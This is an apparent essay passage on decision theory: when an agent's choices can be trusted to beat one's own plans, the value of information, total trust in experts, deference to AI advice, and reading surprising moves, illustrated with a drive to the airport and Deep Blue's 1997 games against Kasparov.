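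estimate × *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

The noisier the estimate, the closer the corrected value is to 0. If Alice's prior for the ten options has *τ* = 1, she halves each estimate. An uncertain option then needs an estimate above 2 to beat the certain 1, so even if all ten are worthless, she picks the good option with probability 0.79. If she had learned from experience that such options are nearly always worthless, she would use a smaller *τ* and almost always pick the good option.

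The correction also restores the argument that more options can't hurt. Suppose the ten uncertain options vary in value with a standard deviation of 1, as Alice's prior assumes. If she halves her estimates, she averages about 1.21, compared with 1 if she has only the certain option. Even without the correction she averages 1.13, because some of the uncertain options are now worth having. So an agent with imperfect judgement can still benefit from extra options, provided she knows how unreliable her estimates are and what such options are usually worth.

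When every estimate is equally noisy and every option has the same prior, the correction lowers the estimates without changing their order. It changes the decision when some estimates are more reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to about twenty coins, and the highest of these is 60. Someone who goes by the labels picks the box marked 60, but all nine of the unreliably labeled boxes contain 45 coins. Another commenter objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The numbers above support this objection, since a prior that was too generous still reduced Alice's result by a fifth. Bob seldom knows how large Alice's errors are, so he also has to allow for some probability that she is incompetent.

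### When others react to her ability

Alice's skill at finding out whether the bridge is open doesn't cause it to close. But people do react to what others know and can do, and their reactions can leave her worse off than she would be without her ability.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considered a community of identical people who will each have 200 units of corn next year with probability 0.6, and 80 units otherwise. They can trade claims that each pay corn in only one of the two cases. If one person secretly learns which case will occur, he can sell the claims he knows to be worthless and buy the others at the old prices. His expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if he also speculates on the change in prices when the news comes out. If everyone learns it before trading starts, prices change at once and nobody gains. When people dislike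 risk and own different amounts of the two kinds of claim, they would pay someone not to announce the news before they had traded, because the announcement could wipe out the value of what they own before they could spread the risk.

Hirshleifer's informed trader gains because he can still trade at the old prices. Anyone who knew of his foresight would have a good reason not to trade with him, just as an insurer has a good reason to refuse a customer known to foresee fires.

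Suppose Alice owns goods worth 100, and a fire would leave her with 36. Her utility is the square root of what she has left, which makes her averse to risk. A fire will happen with probability 0.1, and she can neither prevent it nor save anything. She can insure herself fully for 6.4, which is what the insurer expects to pay out on an ordinary customer. Her expected utility is:

| Situation | What she does | Expected utility |
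|---|---|---|
| She can't foresee fires | Always buys insurance | 9.67 |
| She can foresee fires, and nobody knows | Buys insurance only before a fire | 9.97 |
| She can foresee fires, and the insurer knows | Can't get insurance | 9.60 |

Her ability helps her as long as it is secret, but once the insurer knows about it she is worse off than if she didn't have it. If she could also use her foresight to carry her goods out of the house, this would probably be worth more to her than the insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find a similar trade-off for people who may cause accidents and can buy liability insurance. Learning about their own risk helps them reduce the expected cost of accidents, but it also exposes them to classification risk, the danger that insurers will put them in a more expensive group, and the information can leave them worse off overall.

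This can also happen without insurance. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues note in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that in games where it pays to move first, seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Suppose Alice and another driver approach a narrow tunnel from opposite ends. If the other driver knows that Alice can see him, he can drive in first and rely on her to wait. If he knows that she can't, he may wait himself, for fear of meeting her halfway.

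Extra options can also hurt an agent. A robber has no reason to threaten a cashier who he knows can't open the safe, so being able to open it can put the cashier in danger. According to *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and Zamir, 1997), information in a game can help both players, help only the one who receives it, help only the one who doesn't, or hurt both.

Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are the exception under certain conditions. A chess player's guarantee is the best result he can be sure of against any reply. Extra strategies can't lower it, since he can still play the one that gave him the guarantee before. His opponent may prepare harder against a player known to be strong, but can't push the result below that level. In games that are not zero-sum, the opponent may choose something different, like the driver who enters the tunnel first,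 and the player's guarantee may be far below what he used to get.

One reply is that Alice's position by definition includes what others believe about her, so it includes her being known as clever. Bob then has to imagine that the insurer believes he can foresee fires. He couldn't buy insurance either, so the best plan he could find would be worth 9.60, and Alice does at least that well. Wheeler describes a similar defence of Good's principle, in which supposed exceptions turn out to involve a hidden cost of learning.

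The reply saves the bound in this case, but Bob can then conclude only that Alice does at least as well as he would with her reputation. She may still do worse than he does with his own, since he is insured and gets 9.67.

The reply has more trouble with an insurer who tests every applicant for foresight and refuses those who have it. Bob would be accepted, so he might think Alice's best plan is to apply and buy the insurance, for 9.67. Alice is refused and gets 9.60. The insurer had no opinion about her when she applied, so her reputation can't explain the difference. Bob could add the refusal to his description of her position afterwards, but if he did this whenever her ability turned out to be a disadvantage, no result could count against the bound. He would do better to find out about the test before he makes his forecast and drop the plan, because it only works for someone without Alice's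 ability and so, like the ferry that has stopped running, isn't available to her.

If Alice can give up her advantage in a way others can see, she may be able to recover the loss. Suppose she can foresee fires only a week ahead. The insurer could safely sell her a policy she has to keep for ten years, because she couldn't wait for a fire before buying it. On the same yearly terms as an ordinary customer, she would be back at 9.67.

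### Attitudes to risk and uncertain probabilities

Good assumed that people maximise expected utility, but some theories of rational choice allow other attitudes to risk. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, a person can weight an improvement by less than its probability. For instance, someone who squares probabilities assigns a value of 0.81 to a gamble with a 0.9 chance of utility 1 and a 0.1 chance of utility 0.

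Such a person may have reason to refuse free information. Suppose she can have 0.8 for certain, or a gamble that pays 1 or nothing. The gamble usually has an even chance of winning, and she values it at 0.25. She is offered a free tip. With probability 0.1, she will learn that this time the gamble wins with probability 0.9. She would then take it, because she would value it at 0.81, which is more than 0.8. Otherwise she will keep the 0.8.

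Before hearing the tip, she can see that listening gives her at least 0.8 with probability 0.99 and the full 1 with probability 0.09. She values listening at 0.99² × 0.8 + 0.09² × 0.2, or about 0.786, which is less than the 0.8 she gets by refusing to listen. Under ordinary expected utility, the tip would be worth hearing, since it raises the average from 0.80 to 0.81. This problem can't arise on the drive to the airport, because there are only two outcomes and a driver who squares probabilities still wants the highest probability of arriving on time.

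Free information can also hurt someone who has a range of probabilities for an event and judges each option by the worst case. Suppose she can have 0.4 for certain or bet on a fair coin, winning 1 if it lands heads. The bet is worth 0.5, so she takes it. She also knows nothing about some unrelated claim, so her probabilities for it range from 0 to 1.

After the toss but before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether "the coin landed heads" and the unrelated claim have the same truth value. If they do, the probability of heads becomes the probability that the claim is true, and if they don't, it becomes the probability that the claim is false. Both of those could be anything, so the bet's lowest expected value is now 0 and she takes the 0.4. She can predict this before she hears the answer, so by her own standards she would do better not to listen.

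## What the reasoner must believe about the agent

Good's conditions guarantee the lower bound, but Bob can seldom check them all. He might accept the bound for a simpler reason, such as Alice having caught more flights over the years than he would have. Her record is much weaker evidence that she never makes a mistake he could spot, or that he should let her make all his decisions, though Bob could easily draw these conclusions from it too.

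### Better on average, with a visible blunder

Suppose Alice always knows whether the bridge is open, so she usually gets Bob to his flight with probability 0.905. But one flight in ten leaves from a new terminal, and on those mornings she drives to the old one out of habit. By the time they have turned round, Bob's chance of catching his flight is only 0.40. If he were driving, he would read the ticket and go to the right terminal, with his usual probability of 0.80. Over all their trips, Alice's average is:

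0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.8545

So she does better than Bob's best plan, and the bound of 0.80 is correct as long as he doesn't know which terminal the flight leaves from. Once he reads on the ticket that it leaves from the new one, the bound is twice the 0.40 he should forecast. It would be better still for him to remind her which terminal it is.

Bob therefore can't base a forecast on her average when he recognises the morning as unusual. He needs to believe that she does better than he would on mornings that look like this one to him. The more he knows about the morning, the fewer past drives he can compare it with.

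If Alice is instrumentally efficient, she has no such blunders, whatever Bob knows about the situation and her choice. Efficiency is relative to an observer and a domain. Arbital advises ordinary people to treat a modern chess program as efficient in chess, but doesn't give the same advice to an International Grandmaster with hours to think.

Companies show that an agent can be strong without being efficient. A company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or corrects another mistake that many investors recognised years earlier. Most of those investors would presumably have run the company worse, but they could still see the mistake. It lasted because they couldn't make money by correcting it. By contrast, someone who could foresee a 10% change in a widely traded share's price over the next month could make money from it, and the trading would move the price until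 the error disappeared.

Arbital uses share prices as a model for epistemic efficiency, the corresponding property of an agent's beliefs. The agent's estimates may be wrong, but we can't tell in which direction. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but we still shouldn't expect its estimate to be 10% too high, because it could follow whatever reasoning led us to expect this and correct the estimate itself.

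A commenter on the article turned this into a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. The commenter reasoned that it would correct any bias it knew about and is by definition better than people at predicting its remaining errors, so people could never predict an error it had missed. The proof works only if the superintelligence is better at predicting its errors in every case. If it is only better on average, people might still notice an error it overlooks, as Bob does when he reads the ticket. An agent may also know about a bad habit and be unable to break it. Efficiency is plausible for an agent that can think of everything we can think of and acts on what it finds, but we can't infer efficiency from a good record.

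### Copying an expert's probabilities

Bob can also defer to Alice's beliefs instead of her choices. The obvious way to do this is to follow the reflection principle, which requires him to adopt the expert's probability as soon as he learns it:

P(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *p*) = *p*

If a good weather service gives a 0.7 probability of rain, he should also give it 0.7.

Reflection doesn't work for an expert who isn't sure of being one, whom Dorst and colleagues call modest. Suppose Bob wants to defer to whichever of Alice and Carol is the better judge of traffic, but he doesn't know which one that is. Alice is 0.8 sure that she is. If Bob supposes that Alice is the better judge, he must give that claim a probability of 1 under the supposition. But reflection also requires him to adopt all of Alice's probabilities, including her 0.8 for the same claim. He can't do both, so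 he can't follow reflection if he thinks the expert might be modest. Yet people often defer, sensibly, to experts who doubt their own expertise.

Some philosophers have repaired the principle by having Bob adopt the probabilities that the expert would have on learning that she is the expert. This removes the contradiction, but it also allows Bob to defer to someone who is reliably wrong. Suppose he thinks a coin is equally likely to have landed heads or tails, and an adviser gives a probability of only 0.2 to whichever side it landed on. If the adviser's probability for heads is 0.2, the coin must have landed heads. Both Bob and the adviser would become certain of heads on learning that figure, so the repaired principle holds. But in a bet that wins or loses 1, the adviser always picks the losing side, while Bob could pick a side at random and expect to break even.

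### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues prove that Bob would rather make every decision with Alice's probabilities than with his own if and only if he meets the condition that defines total trust:

E_Bob[*X* | E_Alice[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*

Here *X* can be any number that depends on how things turn out, such as how many minutes the drive will take. If Bob learns only that Alice expects at least 50 minutes, he must also expect at least 50. The condition also covers −*X*, so if he learns only that she expects at most 50, he must too.

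Bob can totally trust a modest expert. Suppose another adviser gives heads a probability of 0.9 if the coin landed heads, and gives tails 0.8 if it landed tails. Reflection fails, because Bob would become certain of heads if he learned that the adviser gave heads 0.9. But the adviser's probability is closer to the truth than Bob's 0.5 in either case, so he would be willing to let it make any decision about the coin.

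Not every expert can earn this trust. Roughly, each set of opinions the expert might have must be a weighted average of the opinions it would hold after learning which set was its own and the other sets it might have had. The good adviser's 0.9 for heads meets this condition because it lies between 1, the figure the adviser would give after learning that its figure was 0.9, and 0.2, the figure it would have given if the coin had landed tails. The perverse adviser's 0.2 fails because it doesn't lie between the corresponding figures, 1 and 0.8.

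Total trust is enough when there are only two options, A and B. Let *X* be the utility of A minus the utility of B. If Alice expects *X* to be above zero, she picks A, and by total trust Bob then expects *X* to be at least zero too. If she expects *X* to be below zero, she picks B, and by the same reasoning Bob expects *X* to be at most zero. So whichever she picks, he expects it to do at least as well as the alternative.

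A weaker belief would not be enough. Suppose Bob would expect only 40 from some gamble after learning that Alice expects at least 50 from it. Someone could then offer Alice a choice between the gamble and a fixed amount just under 50. She would take the gamble whenever she expected at least 50 from it, and Bob would prefer that she take the fixed amount.

Kevin Dorst had conjectured that a similar condition on probabilities alone, including conditional ones, would be enough. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a counterexample. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in three situations. Bob gives these situations probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, so he expects to lose 0.26. The expert might have any of three sets of probabilities, and the gamble's expected gain is at least 0.30 under each. Bob satisfies the condition on probabilities, but he knows that the expert would accept a gamble he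 wants to refuse.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if everyone expects their own estimate to score better than any other specific number they could name. Without this requirement, people could improve their expected score by reporting a number they didn't believe.

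Bob has to expect the expert to do at least as well on all such measures. The most common one for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). Dorst and colleagues describe someone who expects an expert to have a better Brier score on every proposition, but who, on learning that the expert is 0.9 confident of a certain claim, would be only 0.8 confident of it. If a bet on the claim is worth taking only above 0.85 confidence, this person would do better to decide alone. So an expert can have a good average score and still do worse in a certain kind of case.

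### An overconfident expert whom Bob can still trust

*Local Trust*, a post based on the same research, gives an example of trusting someone on a single topic. Bob thinks there is a 0.40 probability of rain tomorrow. He can consult a weather forecaster who only ever uses four figures:

| Her probability of rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | always |
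| 0.75 | 1/3 | 70% of the time |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 25% of the time |
| 0 | 1/5 | never |

She is overconfident when she gives 0.75, and Bob would adopt 0.70 on hearing it, so reflection fails. But if he learns only that her figure is at least 0.75, it might be 1, and his probability of rain becomes:

(1/15 + 1/3 × 0.70) / (1/15 + 1/3) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The same holds for the other thresholds. For example, if he learns that her figure is at most 0.25, his probability falls to 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. He therefore totally trusts her about rain, and would rather let her decide on any bet about it than decide without hearing from her.

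Suppose the bet wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't, so it is worth taking only if the probability of rain is above 0.72. On his own, Bob refuses it and gets 0. The forecaster takes it when her figure is 1 or 0.75. She loses 2 on average when her figure is 0.75, but her gains when it is 1 more than make up for this, so Bob can expect 1/15 × 28 − 1/3 × 2 = 1.20 overall from letting her decide. If the bet wins 25 and loses 75, her gains and losses cancel exactly, and he doesn't expect to lose by leaving the decision to her at any odds.

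He does better still if he hears her figure and then decides for himself. In the 28-to-72 bet, he declines when she says 0.75, because he knows it rains only 70% of the time in those cases, and accepts when she is certain of rain. His expected gain is 1/15 × 28, or about 1.87.

So Bob can trust the forecaster with every bet on rain and still catch her making a mistake. If he hears only that she would take the bet, he puts the probability of rain at 0.75 and agrees with her. If he also hears that her figure was 0.75, he disagrees, so she isn't instrumentally efficient relative to a Bob who knows her figures.

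One reader of the post said that this makes Bob more of an expert on the forecaster's calibration than she is. The reply was that she is an expert on rain and doesn't need to be an expert on how good her own opinions are. Bob might even trust a forecaster who only gives probabilities of 0.6 or 0.4, if it always rains after a 0.6 and never after a 0.4.

The example shows Bob trusting the forecaster on only some topics, even though rain seems to be the only subject. Suppose a bookmaker offers the 28-to-72 bet but cancels it unless the forecaster's figure is exactly 0.75. She would accept and Bob would expect to lose, so he doesn't totally trust her about everything. If he did, and she was also certain of her own expertise, reflection would hold.

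### From total trust back to the lower bound

When Bob lets Alice decide, she chooses the plan that is best by her probabilities and his utilities. If he totally trusts her, he expects the result to be worth at least as much to him as the best plan he could pick himself. This is the lower bound again, E[*U*] ≥ *v*, with his goals in place of hers. Total trust therefore means believing that the bound holds for every decision he might face, when the agent shares his goals.

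To forecast one drive, he needs much less. He can accept the bound for the airport run without considering what Alice thinks about the stock market. She may also beat his best plan without having better probabilities, for example because she has the key to a private road. But trusting her probabilities doesn't help him if she doesn't act on them. She may know that the flight leaves from the new terminal and still drive to the old one.

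Bob can also trust the probabilities of someone whose goals he opposes. Total trust covers every quantity, including how well things go for the other person. So if Bob totally trusts a rival's probabilities and the rival acts on them, Bob should expect the rival to do at least as well, by the rival's goals, as Bob could in the rival's place with the same options. Because Bob opposes those goals, this gives him no reason to let the rival decide for him.

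### Endorsing a choice

Demski's *Meaning & Agency* uses the idea of adopting someone's conclusions to explain what it is to see something as an agent. Demski says that Bob endorses Alice's belief if, on learning that her probability is *p*, he would adopt *p*. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle uses the same formula, but he meant it as a rule about how people should regard their own future beliefs, while Demski treats endorsement as a relation that may or may not hold. For example, someone who plans to be drunk tonight shouldn't endorse the beliefs they will have then.

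We can't simply extend this from probabilities to choices by averaging. If Alice has to choose between doors 1, 2 and 3, an average of 2 might mean that she favours door 2 or that she has no idea. Demski therefore asks what Bob would choose if he had her goal and learned what she had chosen:

Bob's choice by *U*, given that Alice chooses *a*, is *a*

Demski calls this selection endorsement if *U* depends only on the option itself, as when Alice picks the shortest of several routes on a map. It is control endorsement if *U* also depends on the rest of the world, as when she picks the route most likely to get Bob to his flight. According to Demski, Bob sees Alice as an agent if he control-endorses her for some goal. He needn't share the goal, and he needn't be a perfect maximiser, since the definition allows any method of choosing.

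If Alice knows whether the bridge is open, Bob endorses her route. When she takes the bridge, he infers that it is open and would take it too, since it gives 0.95 instead of 0.80. When she takes the ring road, he infers that the bridge is closed and would also avoid it. If he endorses her choice whatever she chooses and whatever else he knows, she is instrumentally efficient relative to him in that decision.

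A reader suggested that Demski really wants total trust. This seems right for beliefs, where endorsement requires an exact match and so excludes the overconfident forecaster. It matters less for choices, because Bob can agree with her choice without agreeing with the estimate behind it.

Demski also hoped to use endorsement to compare agents. If Bob would still follow Carol after learning Alice's choice, but wouldn't still follow Alice after learning Carol's, he presumably trusts Carol more. Demski expected this ordering to be transitive but hadn't checked, and a commenter found a counterexample.

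Suppose Bob has to guess how a fair coin has landed. Carol and Dan have both seen it, but Carol guesses wrong with probability 1/100 and Dan with probability 1/4. Erin guesses heads if Carol is wrong and tails otherwise. Bob follows Carol over Dan because she is wrong less often. He follows Dan over Erin because her guess alone tells him nothing about the coin. But he doesn't always follow Carol over Erin, because when Erin guesses heads, he knows that Carol is wrong and guesses the opposite of what Carol guessed.

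Demski wondered whether some other measure would be transitive. The commenter suspected that counterexamples will exist whenever the experts can carry information about one another, and thought that requiring independence might be too strong. Until someone finds a better measure, Bob can't assume that he can rank every agent he knows on a single scale of trustworthiness, because even a useless adviser can change his opinion of a good one.

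Another objection is that Bob can only recognise agents at least as good as he is. One commenter considers children strongly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Demski replied that children surprise adults often enough in pursuit of their own goals to count as agents much of the time. For the remaining cases, Demski suggested judging children from a "smaller" perspective, with less time, memory or data than an adult has. A third participant added that who is more competent depends on how finely we divide the actions. An adult would do much worse than a child at picking up a toy if he had to choose the force for each of the child's muscles.

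These replies may rescue the definition of an agent, but they don't extend the lower bound. An adult who sees a better move in a child's chess game shouldn't expect the child to do as well as the adult would by following his own best plan. If he calls the child an agent relative to a weaker observer, he gets only the bound that observer could have worked out.

### Taking advice from an AI

Arguments for deferring to AI systems usually start from the systems' accuracy. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, which refers to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, holds that humanity should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible, because they are more likely than ours to be true. This is a claim about averages, so by itself it doesn't rule out a class of questions on which people can see that the system is wrong.

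Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether advice from a system that outperforms us should replace our own reasons or be added to them. The argument for replacing them is that if the system is reliably more accurate than we are, mixing in our own opinions will only make the result worse. Lange rejects this view, which he calls AI preemptionism, for three reasons:

- A system with an impressive record may have missed something that its user knows, and the user will tend to assume that it hasn't.
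- Systems that also shape what people read can entrench their own authority, and they don't show the hesitation or incoherence that might warn people about a human expert.
- A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons of her own.

He recommends treating the system's output as one piece of evidence among others. On his view, people would in practice still defer to the system most of the time. They should hold back or reconsider if the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have evidence that the system plausibly didn't consider.

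Both views are partly right, as the weather forecaster example shows. In the 28-to-72 bet, replacing Bob's opinion with the forecaster's is worth 1.20 to him, and combining the two correctly is worth 1.87. But if he averages her figure with his original 0.40, his probability of rain is only 0.70 even when she is certain of it, so he never takes the bet and ends up with 0. To do better than simply deferring to her, he has to know how often it rains when she gives each figure, not just vaguely feel that his own view should count for something.

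Lange's conditions seem most useful where the user can check them. For example, Bob can check whether Alice has gone to the wrong terminal before, or whether she has seen a text about the bridge. The condition about overlooked evidence is the easiest to abuse, because almost anyone can think of something a system might not have considered.

Someone who takes an agent's advice also depends on the agent's honesty, but someone who forecasts its results doesn't. Total trust applies to the probabilities Alice actually has, and Bob hears only the ones she reports. If she wanted him to miss his flight, she might tell him the bridge was open when she knew it was closed, and better information would let her mislead him more reliably.

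## What to conclude when the agent does something unexpected

Bob makes his forecast before Alice sets off. Once she turns towards the bridge or the ring road, he has new evidence. What he should conclude depends on why he thinks she chose that road.

### A player that copies the forecast

Suppose that Bob is playing Deep Blue and, in every position, assigns a probability to each of its legal moves. A second player, which Arbital calls RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Yudkowsky introduced this kind of player in *Expected Creative Surprises*, using his own guesses about Kasparov. If Bob thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Deep Blue will castle, RandomBlue castles with probability 0.3. In any given position, Bob assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue.

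Bob's predictions can be well calibrated even if RandomBlue plays badly. He is well calibrated if the moves he gives a 5% chance are played 5% of the time. With twenty legal moves, he could achieve this without knowing anything about chess by giving each move a 5% chance. RandomBlue would then play completely at random.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the copy would never make a dreadful move unless the forecaster had wrongly given that move some probability. This is true of moves that Bob can recognise as dreadful, but he can't tell which of the reasonable-looking moves lose, so he has to spread his probability over good and bad ones. Even if RandomBlue had only a 2% chance of making a losing mistake on each turn, its chance of making at least one over forty moves would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. Another commenter pointed out that the copy plays better when the forecaster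 is better. A player drawn from Kasparov's forecasts of his own moves would beat almost anyone, and one drawn from the forecasts of somebody who had solved chess would play perfectly.

The drive to the airport has its own version of RandomBlue. Alice knows whether the bridge is open and takes it whenever it is, so Bob expects her to take it with probability 0.7. Another driver picks the bridge with probability 0.7 without looking. He gets Bob to his flight on time with probability:

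0.7 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.7475

Alice's figure is 0.905. Someone who saw only which road each driver took couldn't tell Alice from the random driver, but her choice depends on whether the bridge is open. The random driver heads for a closed bridge on 21% of mornings and takes the ring road when the bridge is open on another 21%. Alice never does either. The random driver would do better to take the ring road every day.

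In chess, both players can see the whole board, so Deep Blue has no private information. Its moves depend on which positions are winning, which Bob could in principle work out from the rules. Arbital attributes the difference between the two forecasts to Bob's lack of computing power to do this.

### When a surprise is good news

Yudkowsky claims that the more a stronger player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. Arbital makes the same claim about Deep Blue and the opposite claim about RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random. If RandomBlue makes a move that Bob thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, and Bob should expect to win sooner. But Deep Blue plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, so Arbital argues that if it makes a move Bob thought unlikely, the move must be much better than he thought.

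The drive is a counterexample to both claims. Bob assigned a probability of only 0.3 to Alice taking the ring road. If she takes it, the bridge must be closed, and his forecast falls from 0.905 to 0.80. The random driver is equally unlikely to take the ring road, but when he does, Bob's forecast rises from 0.7475 to 0.80. Bob learns nothing about the bridge from this driver's choice, and the ring road is the better route for anyone who doesn't know whether the bridge is open.

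Arbital's argument shows that the surprising option is probably better than Bob thought. It doesn't follow that the agent will do better than Bob expected, because he already expected it to choose the best option available. Suppose there are two moves, *x* and *z*, and Bob estimates that *x* is worth 1 and *z* is worth 0. His errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The agent knows the true values and picks the better move. Before it moves, Bob expects it to get 1.20. If it picks *z*, which has probability 0.24, he lowers that expectation to 0.92. His estimate of *z* has risen from 0 to 0.92, but his estimate of *x* has fallen from 1 to 0.08.

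Now suppose Bob is twice as unsure about *z*, with a standard deviation of 2. The agent picks *z* with probability 0.33, and when it does, Bob's forecast rises from 1.48 to 1.97. So a surprising choice tends to be good news for the agent if Bob knew little about that option's value and had a fairly good idea of the alternatives, and bad news if he knew the surprising option's value and was unsure about the option he expected.

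Both kinds of surprise can occur on the same drive. Suppose there is also a farm track. Bob thinks it has a 5% chance of leading to the airport, whatever the state of the bridge. If it does, taking it gets them there on time with probability 0.99. Alice knows whether the track leads there, and takes it only if it does.

| What Alice does | Bob's probability beforehand | His forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
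| Takes the bridge | 0.665 | 0.95 |
| Takes the ring road | 0.285 | 0.80 |
| Takes the farm track | 0.05 | 0.99 |

Before she turns off, his forecast is 0.909, the average of the last column weighted by the middle column. Any consistent forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities. If every surprising move by Deep Blue raised Bob's estimate of its chances, then every expected move would have to make him slightly more hopeful of beating it.

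Yudkowsky's claim fits a chess player who gives up a queen for no visible reason. The value of such a move depends on a long calculation that Bob can't do, and a strong player wouldn't risk the move without doing it. The claim fits much less well if the player breaks off an attack and retreats to a solid position, since he has probably discovered that the attack fails. Arbital's article on the time-machine metaphor covers both cases: if a modern chess program makes a move that didn't look strong, either it has found something and is about to do exceptionally well, or the move we preferred was surprisingly poor. This version seems right, as long as the program is working properly and is too strong for us to find its mistakes.

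### When something may have gone wrong

A surprising action may also be a sign of a fault. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% probability that the agent has a fault. It would take a certain strange action with probability 0.20 if it had the fault and 0.01 if it didn't. After it takes that action, the probability of a fault is:

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0100 / 0.0195 ≈ 0.51

Suppose Alice turns down an unmarked lane, and the fault in question is that she might be feverish and confused. If she is well, she presumably knows something about the lane, so suppose Bob's chance of catching his flight is 0.95. If she is ill, suppose it is 0.20. With a 0.51 chance that she is ill, his forecast is now 0.51 × 0.20 + 0.49 × 0.95, or about 0.57. If he had ruled out illness, the same turn would have made him almost sure he would catch his flight.

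The action is evidence of a fault only because it is twenty times as likely with the fault as without it. If there were a hundred such lanes and a feverish driver were no more likely than a healthy one to choose this lane, the probability of a fault would stay at 5%, however odd the turn looked. The prior also matters, because if it were 0.1% instead of 5%, the strange action would raise the probability of a fault only to about 2%.

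Bob can learn more by waiting for Alice's next action. If it is equally strange and independent of the first, the probability that Alice is faulty would rise from 51% to 95%. An ordinary action would lower it only to 46%, because even a faulty agent acts normally most of the time.

The least reliable number is 0.01, Bob's estimate of how often a healthy agent would act this way. He can't follow the agent's reasoning, so some of its best actions will look bizarre to him. If the true figure were 0.05, the probability of a fault would be only 17%. A weak chess player who assumed that a grandmaster in good form makes moves he can't explain only 1% of the time would soon conclude that something was wrong with any grandmaster he watched.

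Alternatively, Alice may have a different goal from the one Bob assumed, or someone else may be choosing her route. Bob can assess these explanations in the same way, by asking how probable each was beforehand and how likely the action would be if it were true. All three kinds of explanation came up in the games between Kasparov and Deep Blue.

### Deep Blue's odd move in 1997

In the first game of the 1997 match, Kasparov was already winning when Deep Blue moved a rook to the far side of the board on its 44th turn. He won immediately afterwards. Murray Campbell, one of the engineers who built Deep Blue, explains the move in Foo's (2014) radio piece *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. He says the program had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* adds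 that the team fixed the bug before the second game.

The statistician Nate Silver made the story famous by arguing that Kasparov couldn't explain the move, took it for a sign of superior intelligence, and lost the second game as a result. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) describes a documentary in which Silver called the move "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, repeats that the move puzzled him and that he attributed it to superior intelligence, but describes the bug only as alleged.

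Kasparov rejects this account. His longtime aide Mig Greengard told Foo that when he asked Kasparov about it, Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move didn't affect his later play. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov's book also attacks Silver's version. Boyd, of the University of Houston, thinks the move clearly had some effect on Kasparov, but that nobody will ever fully understand how it changed his play.

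The evidence for the bug is much stronger than the evidence for its effect. Campbell was in a position to know why the program made the move. He says he heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to find the logic in it, but he presents the move's effect on Kasparov as a theory and admits he doesn't know whether it is true. Kasparov might be reluctant to admit that a random move had unsettled him, but his denial fits what he said after the first game. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), he commented that the computer had played just as he expected.

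Whatever Kasparov thought, a bug was a reasonable guess. Deep Blue had recently been rebuilt, and its programmers were still changing it between games. The move also made it lose sooner. A very deep search might have found that every other move lost too, but that would not have been a strong reason to choose this one. A program choosing at random could easily have made a similar move.

### A resignation in a drawn position

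Kasparov had better reasons to revise his opinion of the machine after the second game. He knew that chess programs tended to grab unprotected pieces, so he offered Deep Blue material, expecting to counterattack once it accepted. Deep Blue declined on its 36th move. In notes from 1997 that Friedel reprints, the grandmaster John Nunn called this remarkable, because most programs, including the leading commercial ones, would have taken the material. Deep Blue's next move blocked Kasparov's last chance of counterplay.

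In ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move*, grandmaster Yasser Seirawan describes Deep Blue's play as very refined defence by a side that was already ahead, and says it badly unsettled Kasparov. Kasparov came to suspect that a strong human player had intervened. His reasoning had the same form as the fault calculation, since a grandmaster might well have declined the material and the programs he knew would almost certainly have taken it. But he based his estimate for programs on machines weaker than Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second. According to Hoekenga, there was no real evidence of human interference.

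On its 44th move, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square. Nunn marked the move as an error and gave another king move that would have kept the win. Kasparov could have brought his queen into White's position and forced a draw by checking the king repeatedly. He resigned a move later without trying this. By the next day, people following the match on the internet had found the draw, and his friends told him about it.

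Greengard and Campbell disagree about the bug but explain this mistake similarly. Greengard says Kasparov assumed that the computer would never have allowed a draw, although he would have tried the idea against a human opponent, who might have miscalculated. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated Deep Blue and thought it incapable of such an error. If they are right, Kasparov treated the machine as instrumentally efficient because of one excellent move. He had little basis for that, since he had beaten it the day before.

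Even a high opinion of Deep Blue didn't justify resigning. A loss scores 0 and a draw scores half a point. If Kasparov had given himself even a 5% chance of a draw, playing on would have been worth 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 points, and resigning was worth nothing. Playing on would only have taken the time and energy of a few more moves, though that might matter to a tired player with four games left. The match was level before the final game and Kasparov lost the match by one point, so an extra half-point from this game could have mattered a great deal.

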